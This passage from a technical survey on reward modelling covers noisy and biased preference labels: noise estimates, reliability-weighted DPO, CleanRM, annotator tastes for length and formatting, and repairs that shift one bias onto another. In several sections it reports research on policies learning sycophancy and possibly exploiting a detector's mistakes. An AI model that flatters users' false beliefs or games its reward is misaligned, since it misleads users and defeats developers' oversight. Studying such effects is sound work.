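The method works if mistakes are scattered, but if the annotators share a preference, all ten models learn it. Suppose an answer is five units longer than its rival and one unit less accurate. Its true log-odds are −2, but annotators who add 0.8 per unit of length judge it at +2 and give it 88% of the labels. The reward models agree with those labels, so the labels that contradict them are the 12% that correctly favour the shorter answer. A developer who reversed these would make every label on such pairs wrong. GPT-4 would not reveal the mistake if it also favours longer answers.

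Wide margins don't make data safe to train on either. Wang and colleagues did not get their best reward model by training on only the tenth of the data with the highest margins. Training loss quickly fell to nearly zero while validation loss rose, which they attribute to the model learning surface patterns. Label smoothing improved results on this subset. Similarly, in OpenAI's experiments, described earlier, student models fitted errors that followed prompt length faster than random errors. A filter that keeps labels the model learns easily will tend to keep systematic errors like these.

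### The 39% estimate for HH-RLHF

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* gives estimates of the share of noisy labels in five public datasets. The estimates are 39.0% for HH-RLHF and 47.8% for SHP, which consists of comparisons between Reddit comments, but 6.1% for UltraFeedback, 3.6% for HelpSteer and 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF.

These figures come from Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a model's predicted probabilities. Broadly, it flags a label when the model gives the other label a probability at least as high as the model's average probability for that label on examples that carry it. If the model can barely predict the labels, these averages are close to one half, and Cleanlab can flag nearly half of the data. A high count may therefore reflect a weak model or a hard prediction task as well as bad labels.

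For HH-RLHF, the task was probably harder than judging pairs, because the researchers seem to have labelled each answer separately as good or bad. They counted 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs. An annotator who prefers the less harmful of two harmful answers has not called it good. A model that scores that answer by itself may rate it as bad, and Cleanlab would then flag a correct preference. This could help explain why the estimates are so high for the two datasets built from comparisons and low for the three with ratings of individual answers.

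Even a reward model that matched the true reward exactly would disagree with many honest labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if every pair had true log-odds of 0.45, 39% of labels would favour the worse answer even with no additional flips. Annotators with different values add further disagreement.

The count also leaves out errors that a model can predict. If a preference for longer responses decided many labels, the model would learn it, and Cleanlab would not flag those labels. So 39% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of wrong labels. Other estimates for the same dataset are lower. Wang and colleagues' ten models contradicted 25% of labels, though they had been trained on those same labels and could have memorised some of the errors. Wu estimated the original error rate at 10–15%.

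For the same reason, a low estimate is weak evidence of quality. A language model supplied UltraFeedback's ratings, and one judge's ratings, including the effects of any biases it has, are easier to predict than a crowd's. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling* nevertheless uses the three low estimates to justify treating those datasets as a reliable standard in its experiments.

### Error rates that vary between pairs

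Several methods from 2025 and 2026 drop the assumption of a single error rate. Xu and colleagues use the flip formula given earlier but give each pair its own flip probability, ε. A logistic regression predicts ε from properties of the pair, and training alternates between updating this regression and updating the policy. A pair has no effect on the policy when ε is one half, and pushes it against the recorded label when ε is higher.

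Xu and colleagues predict ε from the average length of the two answers and the size of the gap between their lengths, along with the same two measures of text predictability and implied reward. They chose these properties because long or convoluted answers are harder to judge, and designed them to stay the same when the two answers are swapped. The properties suit errors caused by difficulty. But annotators who like length err when the shorter answer is better and rarely when the longer one is, and the size of the length gap is the same in both cases. A developer could add a property that records which answer is longer, but the labels alone would not be enough to separate the annotators' taste for length from a real advantage of longer answers.

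*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling*, which deals with ratings of single answers, replaces the flip model with the assumption that similar answers should get similar scores. It pairs every labelled answer with every prediction of the reward model and gives each pair a penalty. The penalty is the squared distance between the two answers' embeddings (numerical representations of their content) plus the mismatch between the label and the predicted score. The method then matches labels to predictions so that the total penalty is as small as possible, but a set fraction of the labels may stay unmatched. A label that contradicts the scores of similar answers incurs a high penalty when matched to them, so it tends to drop out of training. The best fraction of labels to keep was roughly one minus the noise rate, which developers seldom know.

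With artificial flips on HelpSteer, this method reduced the mean squared error of the predicted scores from 0.083 to 0.063. Allowing labels to stay unmatched reduced it to 0.065 even without the embeddings. The method needs correct labels to be more consistent across similar answers than noisy ones, a limitation stated in the paper. Annotators' shared tastes can reverse this pattern. If most annotators reliably approve of long answers, the inconsistent labels include correct ones from the few who noticed that a long answer was wrong.

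### Random and feature-dependent flips compared

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested their own method and several others on both kinds of error. Their method gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the label is fully trusted, at 0.5 it has no influence, and at 0 training treats it as reversed. Training starts from an ordinary DPO fit. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 if the fit agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly, and the weight falls as the contradiction grows stronger. The method then retrains the policy with the new weights and repeats both steps.

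Any such method is limited when each pair has only one label. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true reward, and knew that half of the labels were reversed, would misjudge whether a particular label was reversed with probability 1/(1 + exp(d)), where d is the absolute value of the pair's true log-odds. That probability is 12% when d is 2. Finding every reversed label among n pairs requires log-odds on the order of log n, which is 12 for a dataset as large as HH-RLHF, and annotators would almost never disagree on pairs with log-odds that large.

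In the simulations, the true reward was a weighted sum of 10 or 50 features, and between 10% and 40% of labels were flipped. The flips were either random or concentrated on pairs with high values of a feature that did not affect the true reward. Relative error is the distance between the estimated and true weight vectors, divided by the length of the true one. The angle between the two vectors, in radians, measures how accurately the estimate captures the features' relative importance.

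| Method | Random flips: relative error | Random flips: angle | Feature-dependent flips: relative error | Feature-dependent flips: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on correct labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.153 |
| DPO on flipped labels | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| Robust DPO | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.592 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.526 | 0.566 |

Reliability weighting removed 53% of the relative error added by random flips, but only 28% of that added by feature-dependent flips. Robust DPO lowered the relative error under both kinds of flips but did not improve the angle, so it only undid the shrinkage of the weights. Under feature-dependent flips, reliability weighting corrected about 1.4 degrees of a 34-degree error. Random flips also left a large angle, but this was sampling error, which more data would reduce, because random flips in this design don't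 pull the estimate in any particular direction. Much of the error from feature-dependent flips would remain even with more data. At a 40% flip rate, every method was off by about 58 degrees.

The figures for feature-dependent flips come from simulations with skewed features. When the features were normally distributed, flips tied to the irrelevant feature harmed the direction no more than random flips did. The simulated flips are also a milder test than a preference that annotators share. They reverse the label whichever answer was better, so they do not consistently favour answers with more of the irrelevant feature, whereas annotators who like length err only towards the longer answer.

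In their theoretical analysis, Luo and colleagues describe a case closer to a shared taste. The wrong labels fall exactly on the pairs that a rival reward would order differently from the true one, so the recorded labels follow the rival reward. Ordinary DPO then moves towards the rival reward, its fit agrees with the wrong labels, and reliability weighting stays close to where it started. This can happen even when only a minority of labels are wrong.

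The method did much better on scattered mistakes in obvious cases. When flips occurred only on pairs with log-odds of at least 3.5, it flagged 95% of the flipped labels and fewer than 1% of the correct ones.

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with labels flipped only at random. As the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%, ordinary DPO's win rate against a policy trained on the original labels fell from 46% to 35%. With reliability weighting, the win rate stayed between 53% and 55%, even though the weighting identified only about 30% of the flipped labels and at least half of the labels it flagged had not been flipped. A rival method, PLC-DPO, achieved the same win rates although its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than random corrections would. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped,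 so their advantage must come at least partly from something other than finding the flips. A good win rate on noisy data is therefore poor evidence that a method would find biased labels.

### What a few clean labels add

Methods that use only the recorded labels rely on one of two assumptions. Loss corrections and symmetric losses need the labels to favour the better answer in every kind of pair. Filters and reweighting need wrong labels to fit the overall pattern less well than right ones. A bias that all annotators share can break both assumptions.

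Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, show why outside information is necessary. They give each answer two error rates, μ for recording a good answer as bad and ν for recording a bad answer as good. The chance that an annotator records the answer as good is then

(1 − μ − ν) × (chance that it is good) + ν

Suppose annotators approve 60% of answers of a certain kind. This could mean that 60% are good and the annotators make no mistakes, or that only half are good and the annotators approve all of those plus a fifth of the bad ones (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6). More labels from the same annotators can't distinguish the two cases, but clean labels on similar answers can.

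CleanRM uses the clean labels to train a small network that estimates the two rates, μ and ν, for each answer. The method uses these rates to convert the recorded label (1 for good, 0 for bad) into an estimate of the true one, (label − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). Training adjusts the network to reduce the distance, measured by optimal transport, between these estimates and the clean labels on similar answers. Finally, the reward model trains on a corrected loss of the kind Natarajan and colleagues introduced, with separate rates for each answer.

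Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest at rates that varied with the answer. They measured R², the share of the variation in true scores that the reward model explains, which is negative for a model that does worse than always predicting the average:

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
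| One error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

On UltraFeedback, about 60% of the reserved clean labels, or 3% of the training data, provided most of the benefit. But using clean labels did not guarantee success. On HelpSteer, the optimal-transport method scored 0.286 without any, better than seven of the eight methods that used them.

Unlike a single flip rate, CleanRM's two rates can represent a preference for long answers, which would have a high ν and a low μ. Pan and colleagues did not test this, since they generated their errors from a reward model's predictions. They also worked only with ratings of single answers and left pairs to future work.

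Luo and colleagues' simulations also illustrate how much it matters how a developer uses clean labels. Every method had clean labels for 20% of the comparisons, a quarter of the number of training pairs, but used them only to choose its settings. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so an ordinary fit to the clean labels alone would have an angle error of roughly 0.3, twice that of a fit to correct labels on the full training set. Reliability weighting had a lower error than that when 10% of labels had feature-dependent flips (0.24), but a higher one at 20% (0.38) and 30% (0.63).

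Fewer clean labels are enough if the developer already suspects that annotators favour a particular property. With 400 clean labels on pairs of equally accurate answers that differ by one unit of length, the standard error of the length weight is about 0.1, so a taste for length with a weight of 0.8 would be easy to detect. The clean labels have to come from a source without that taste. If the experts who provide them also favour long answers, CleanRM will estimate that the original annotators made no errors in that direction and will leave the bias in place.

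## How is a shared annotator bias found and removed?

Majority voting can't remove a bias that all annotators share, and neither can a loss function designed for noisy labels. A developer has to work out what the annotators favour, or get some labels from people who don't share the bias. Most research on shared biases concerns preferences for length, formatting, a confident tone and agreement with the user.

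### What annotators and reward models favour

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for shared annotator preferences in Skywork, a public collection of preference data used to train many leading open reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. Answers with lists may also have better content, so these figures alone don't establish a bias.

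The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite answers so that the two versions in a pair differed mainly in one of five properties: structure, length, jargon, vagueness or flattery. For each property, three people judged each of 100 pairs, as did several reward models and language-model judges. The models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five properties, their choices differed from those of the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. On average, having more of a property correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

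In ordinary pairs, long answers often contain more useful content, and a reward model may attribute part of people's preference for that content to length. The model can therefore favour a property that people don't favour when they see it in isolation.

Tastes also differ between groups of annotators. Movva et al. found in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, while the annotators of HH-RLHF and PRISM dislike them. Users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

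### Recent measurements on five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four leading reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa. For school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, a concise version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. The older model usually chose the padded correct answer over the wrong one, but did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise. Several newer models were instead more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

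All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the one without the hedge higher.

To test for agreement with the user, the researchers selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a suggested answer from the user to the prompt. The table gives the share of cases in which the reward model favoured the user's suggestion:

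| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

An ideal reward model would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depended on the position of the correct answer in a list of options and, weakly, on how closely an answer resembled a particular language model's writing. Annotators' tastes, pretraining and earlier attempts at repair could all have contributed to these biases, and the tests can't separate their effects.

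### From biased labels to a biased policy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically how a taste in the labels reaches the policy. By sycophancy they mean agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed. By the formula given earlier for training under a KL penalty, the odds that the policy agrees with the user change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (average of exp(reward/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of exp(reward/β) over correcting answers)

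Suppose the starting policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every answer that agrees scores 0.5 higher than every answer that corrects the belief. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the trained policy agrees 41% of the time. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.25, it agrees 76% of the time. A policy that starts at 1% reaches only 7% with β = 0.25, so rarely agreeing at the start gives a policy some protection.

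Under a strong penalty, whether agreement rises or falls depends on whether agreeing or correcting answers have the higher average reward. Under a weak penalty, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose 30% of the policy's answers agree with the user. Of these, nine in ten score 0 and the rest score 3, for an average of 0.3, while all correcting answers score 0.5. At β = 10, agreement falls slightly, but at β = 1 it rises to 43%. Best-of-N has a similar effect. If an answer scores higher than a fraction u of the policy's answers, best-of-N multiplies its probability by N × u^(N−1).

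The difference in reward comes from the labels on mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and data is unlimited, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds with which they prefer the agreeing answer. This average can be negative even when agreeing answers get most of the labels. For example, if annotators prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine tenths of mixed pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, agreeing answers get 54% of the labels. The average log-odds are still −0.09, because the strong preference for correction in a few pairs outweighs the mild preference for agreement in the others.

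To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N increased, best-of-N selected agreeing answers more often on those prompts and less often on the rest.

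The researchers measured the reward gap on one model's answers and selected from another model's answers, so the test is not circular. But it covers only the step from reward to policy. The step from labels to reward is supported by the proof and by a 2024 finding by Sharma and colleagues that annotators favour answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person may hold the false belief.

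### Regressing rewards on named features

One way to find a bias is to list features that might affect the reward and estimate a weight for each. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, used the equation

reward = constant for the pair + sum of (weight × feature) + error

where each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. The constant absorbs whatever the two answers share, including the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo marked 19 features in HH-RLHF, and the researchers fitted the equation to the scores of two reward models, one trained with HH-RLHF and an earlier one trained without it. The weight on harmlessness was −0.85 in the earlier model and 2.09 in the later one. The weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the later model still rewarded good style for its own sake, on a scale running from about −8.5 to 6.2.

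The later reward model contradicted the annotators on 26% of pairs, about the same share as Wang and colleagues' ten models. Not all of these contradictions are errors by the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo, judging helpfulness and harmlessness, agreed with the annotators on only 34% of the pairs where both the earlier and the later model contradicted them, compared with 86% of the pairs where both models agreed with them.

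A regression can give misleading weights if it leaves out a feature that matters. The reward model in the earlier example gives accuracy a weight of 2 and length a weight of 0.8. If answers one unit longer are on average half a unit more accurate, a regression that leaves out accuracy will give length a weight of 0.8 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8. Even if the reward model gave length no weight, this regression would give it a weight of 1.

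Some features are easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraph breaks. Others, such as eloquence and helpfulness, require judgement, and Revel and colleagues found that some of their feature labels changed when a different language model supplied them.

### Editing one feature at a time

Editing an answer avoids much of this confusion, because the developer can change one feature and try to keep the rest fixed. Language models can do the editing, but they also make unrequested changes, such as correcting typos. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. For an answer that has the feature, they calculate

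effect = reward(answer with the feature removed and then restored) − reward(answer with the feature removed)

Suppose a positive tone adds 0.5 to the reward, and rewriting also corrects typos, which adds 0.3. Comparing a positive original with its negative rewrite gives an effect of only 0.2, while comparing a negative original with its positive rewrite gives 0.8. After a second rewrite, neither version has typos, and the difference is 0.5 in both cases.

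The method relies on the assumptions that unrequested changes do not depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the feature's effect. The first assumption may fail for length, because a model has more opportunity to introduce mistakes when it lengthens an answer than when it shortens one.

A feature's effect on the reward is a bias only if the feature shouldn't matter. Bharadwaj and colleagues created their pairs with this method and judged reward models against people's choices. By that standard, structure was the least serious of the five biases, with only about 15% disagreement between reward models and people, because people also chose the structured version. If people's liking for lists is itself a bias, comparing a reward model with their choices can't reveal it.

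### Comparing ordinary labels with better-informed ones

A better standard is a source that doesn't share the bias, such as an answer key or experts with time to check each claim. The developer has ordinary annotators and experts label the same pairs, then groups the results by feature. In the earlier example, ordinary annotators chose the longer answer 57% of the time when it was one unit longer and 0.25 units less accurate. Experts with no bias toward length would choose it 38% of the time. With 200 such pairs, the standard error of that 19-point difference is about 5 points.

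When annotators disagree with experts, and their disagreements mostly favour the longer answer, that is evidence of bias. The overall rate of disagreement is less informative, because careless annotators disagree with experts too. Comparing annotators with experts doesn't reveal tastes that the experts share, and it provides little information about kinds of answers that are rare in the sample.

### Biases nobody has named

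Regression and editing test only the features a developer has thought of, as Revel and colleagues acknowledge. Several newer methods search for candidate features automatically. *What's In My Human Feedback?* applied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal representation into many separate features, to seven preference datasets. It found that LMArena users disliked refusals, and relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

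The method in *UNMASK* (2026) searches for surface properties that predict which answer is labelled as better. In RewardBench 2, it found length thresholds, counts of list items and apologetic refusals without being given any of them in advance. On the part that tests precise instruction-following, none of its 95 candidate properties was a significant predictor. The labels there may still follow a surface property that the search has no way to express.

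*RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from a reward model's scores instead. From 50 pairs, it identified six suspicious patterns, including needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Further training on data built from such patterns improved three reward models on two tests of bias. These methods find more candidate patterns, but someone still has to decide which are poor reasons for preferring an answer. Apologetic refusals, for example, may be the right response to a dangerous request.

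### Adding counterexamples

After identifying a bias, a developer can correct it most directly by adding training pairs that contradict it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted property and rewrote the rejected answer to include it. After further training on these pairs, the reward models' preferences differed from people's in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%. The rate fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but only 3 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not favoured structure or flattery more than people did before this training, so the extra pairs made them penalise both too heavily.

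### Subtracting a direction or a penalty

Fein and colleagues repair a trained reward model without retraining it, a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. Just before computing the score, a reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers average h over examples with the unwanted feature and over matched examples without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p. They then remove some or all of that direction:

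new h = h − α × (p · h) × p

When α = 1, the repair removes the entire component of h along p. If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, this subtracts the part of the score that came from p.

This reduced the correlation between length and reward in the DeBERTa model from 0.61 to 0.07 on RewardBench 2. Average accuracy across the five models rose from 62.1% to 62.8% in best-of-N selection on mathematics problems, but fell from 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2. The researchers describe this fall as no significant loss, but their test allowed for a drop of up to 5 points.

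The method works less well when the direction also contains useful information. Fully removing the directions for stated confidence raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Every setting that reduced agreement with users' wrong suggestions also did some other harm, such as reducing agreement with their right ones. Formatting may be easier to isolate. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to identify style features. Suppressing those features raised the scores of six reward models on the hard part of a benchmark by an average of 7.3 points.

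A simpler repair is to subtract a penalty for each unit of length, but the right size is hard to choose. A developer who relied on the regression that omits accuracy would subtract 1.8 per unit from a reward that adds only 0.8. The new reward would penalise length by 1 per unit, so a correct answer that needed more space could score lower than a short wrong one.

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the exact penalty that keeps the policy from agreeing with false beliefs more often than it did before training. Of all the policies that meet this condition, the penalty gives the one closest to the result of ordinary training. It equals β times the logarithm of the ratio in the odds formula, or zero if that is negative. In the example where agreeing answers score 0.5 more, the penalty is 0.5. Applying it requires a detector for agreement with false beliefs, and a policy could learn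 to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also doesn't remove any sycophancy the policy had before training.

### Correcting many labels with a few trusted ones

*ABC-Align* doesn't require the developer to name the bias. It combines a small set of trusted human labels with many cheap labels from a "teacher", typically a language model. The teacher also labels the trusted items, so the developer can measure its error on them. Each training step uses three gradients: H from the trusted labels, T from the teacher's labels on the same n items, and U from the teacher's labels on a much larger set. The estimator is

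update = (1 − a − b) × T + a × H + b × U

With a = b = 1, this becomes U + (H − T), the teacher's gradient on the large set plus a correction for its average error. The same arithmetic works for a percentage. Suppose the teacher prefers the longer answer in 57% of 100,000 pairs. On 400 pairs labeled by both the teacher and the experts, the teacher prefers it in 58% and the experts in 39%. The corrected estimate for the large set is 57 − (58 − 39) = 38%.

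If B is the teacher's bias, the bias of the update is (1 − a) × B. Setting a to 1 removes the bias, but the update then inherits random error from the small trusted set, and more teacher labels can't reduce that error below a certain level. *ABC-Align* accepts some bias in exchange for less random error. When the teacher's set is very large, the best value is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where S is the part of the variance in the trusted gradients that the teacher's gradients can't predict. If B² equals S/n, then a is one half and half of the bias remains. With ten times as many trusted labels, 9% remains. The best b depends on a and on how closely the teacher's gradients track the trusted ones. The method adjusts both values during training.

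This choice minimises the squared error of each update, which counts bias and random error equally. For a reward model, bias is usually worse because it doesn't cancel over successive updates as random error does. A variant of the method gradually removes the remaining bias but uses some extra memory.

The correction also assumes that the trusted labels are right and that both sets of items are random samples from the same distribution. Once training changes the kinds of answers a policy gives, an error measured on the old answers may no longer apply. In the reinforcement learning version, both sources therefore score new answers at every step, which requires trusted scores throughout training.

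### When removing one bias strengthens another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) challenge the usual evidence that such repairs work, including evidence for the method that several of them had developed. Developers normally test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of prompts and answers, called the audit distribution. Regressing the reward on a list of features across this set gives each feature a weight. The standard repair subtracts the unwanted feature, multiplied by its weight, from the reward. Rerunning the regression on the same set then gives that feature a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the repair always appears to succeed.

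What matters in practice is the policy-induced distribution, meaning the answers that a policy gives after it has been optimised against the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the repaired reward with one trained on the original. They classify the repair by what happens to the true reward and to other spurious features, which are features that don't affect true quality:

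| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

To look for substitution in practice, they trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against one of the Skywork reward models, with a penalty for each token. They used no penalty, a moderate one and a strong one, with four training runs for each. As the penalty increased, the results changed as follows:

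| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both. The researchers attribute these changes to two things: hedges use up tokens, and reward models already favour answers without them.

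The experiment doesn't establish that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and having less room to reason or give details could also have made the answers worse. The researchers set the size of the penalty by hand, and a penalty matched to the reward model's actual bias toward length might do less damage. Even so, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the repair a success.

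### Why no audit score can settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues prove that better audit scores can't solve this problem in general. They construct four cases with the same reward model, repair, true reward and audit distribution, so every audit score is the same in all four, even one calculated from the true reward. Only the starting policy differs, but the four outcomes are success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection.

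For example, suppose the reward is 2 × accuracy + 0.8 × length, only accuracy actually matters, and the repair removes the length term. If the features of the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution and β is 1, the repair changes the average of each feature by −0.8 times its covariance with length. Covariance is positive when two features tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

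| Covariance of length with accuracy | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | Success |
| −0.25 | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.4 | Contaminated success |
| +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.4 | Harmful substitution |
| +0.25 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | Overcorrection |

If the starting policy's longer answers contain more hedging, shortening them makes the policy more confident. If its longer answers are also more accurate, shortening them makes it less accurate. An audit based on other models' answers doesn't reveal either relationship.

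The proof shows only that identical audit scores can accompany different outcomes, so audit scores may still be informative in most cases. In this example, a developer could measure the covariances by auditing the starting policy's own answers, but standard benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, mostly from other models. In more complicated cases, the relationships may also change during training.

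Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people describing conflicts. Reddit users had judged these people to be at fault. Answers that sided with them were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy in such conversations, although it had no clear effect on sycophancy in the training experiment.

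### Testing repairs on the policy's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on repairs and found that none reported enough evidence to establish that the repair worked. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, including two where the fall appeared only when they retested the method. Twelve others reported that quality improved after optimisation, but did not track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in quality after optimisation.

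One of the retested methods, a length correction by Huang and colleagues, reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models then scored shorter answers higher, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. Best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt, so only the correlation within prompts affects its result. For one reward model, accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points. Mechanistic reward shaping did better, improving quality with four of the five reward models.

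The remedy is to optimise a policy against both the original and the repaired reward, then measure the true reward and every listed feature in the answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is enough to distinguish the outcomes, which follows almost directly from their definitions. They recommend best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two starting policies from different model families. Developers should track at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and report the overall scale of the reward before and after the repair, since scale matters under a KL penalty.

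Under this strict standard for success, any change in another spurious feature counts against a repair, even a reduction in overconfidence, so the lack of a fully certified success doesn't mean that all 30 repairs failed. The test also requires a trustworthy measure of true quality, which is easier to obtain for mathematics than for open-ended advice. New labels from the same annotators wouldn't provide one, because they would reflect the same tastes. Tracking several features can rule out substitution only among those features, so a policy could still shift towards a bias that nobody has identified.

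## What does a reward model do where it has no training data?

Better labels can't correct a reward model's scores for kinds of answers that appear in no training pair. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, using a toy setting with eight prompts, eight answers and an annotator who never made a mistake. Each prompt had one right answer, which the annotator compared with two wrong answers chosen at random. The reward model trained on these comparisons was still far from the true reward, and the policy trained against it was far from the best policy.

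Five of the seven wrong answers to each prompt never appear in a comparison for that prompt. Yan and colleagues blame the errors on this thin coverage and on disturbances in training. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, which would take a second run with all seven comparisons for each prompt. The policy did learn the right answers when its reward also used three more reward models trained from different random starting points. Because the ideal labels were the same, this suggests that the errors depended partly on chance.

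### Measuring coverage

Researchers who study reinforcement learning from fixed datasets measure coverage with the single-policy concentrability coefficient. In its simplest form, given in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), it is the smallest number C for which every prompt and answer satisfies

probability under the policy / probability in the training data ≤ C

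The top of the fraction is how often the policy produces the answer, and the bottom is how often the data contains it. "Single-policy" means that the data has to cover only the policy of interest, not every possible policy. Take one prompt with three possible answers:

| Answer | Share of training data | Share of policy's answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 0.33 |
| B | 35% | 20% | 0.57 |
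| C | 5% | 60% | 12 |

The coefficient is the largest ratio, 12, so the reward model's mean squared error on the policy's answers can be up to 12 times its mean squared error on the training data. Its typical error can be up to √12 times as large, or about 3.5 times. The worst case occurs when all the error falls on answer C. If C never appeared in the data, the coefficient would be infinite and there would be no limit on the error.

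Preference pairs need a different version, because a reward model learns only differences in reward. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supply one. For any two answers, let the gap error of a candidate reward function be the true difference in reward minus the difference that the candidate gives. The coefficient is then the largest value, over all candidates, of

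average gap error between the policy's answers and reference answers / root-mean-square gap error on training pairs

or zero if no candidate makes this positive. The candidates are all the reward functions that the model could represent. The reference answers give the policy something to be compared with, and Zhan and colleagues recommend taking them from the training data. The top of the fraction measures how much a candidate underrates the policy, and the bottom measures how badly it fits the pairs. The coefficient is large when some candidate fits the training pairs well but still misjudges the policy.

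For example, suppose the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and fabricated sources, as before. In 90% of training pairs, the answers differ by one unit of accuracy, and in the other 10%, by one unit of fabricated sources. If the policy's answers are one unit more accurate than the reference answers, the squared coefficient is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If they have one fewer unit of fabricated sources, the squared coefficient is 1/0.1, or 10. The number of labels in Zhan and colleagues' guarantee grows in proportion to the squared coefficient, so the guarantee requires nine times as many labels for the second policy. If no pair differs in fabricated sources, the coefficient for that policy is infinite.

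When annotators judge whole answers, the training data has to cover whole answers. If an answer has ten steps, and each step is twice as likely under the policy as in the training data, the whole answer is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step separately isn't enough in general, even with unlimited data.

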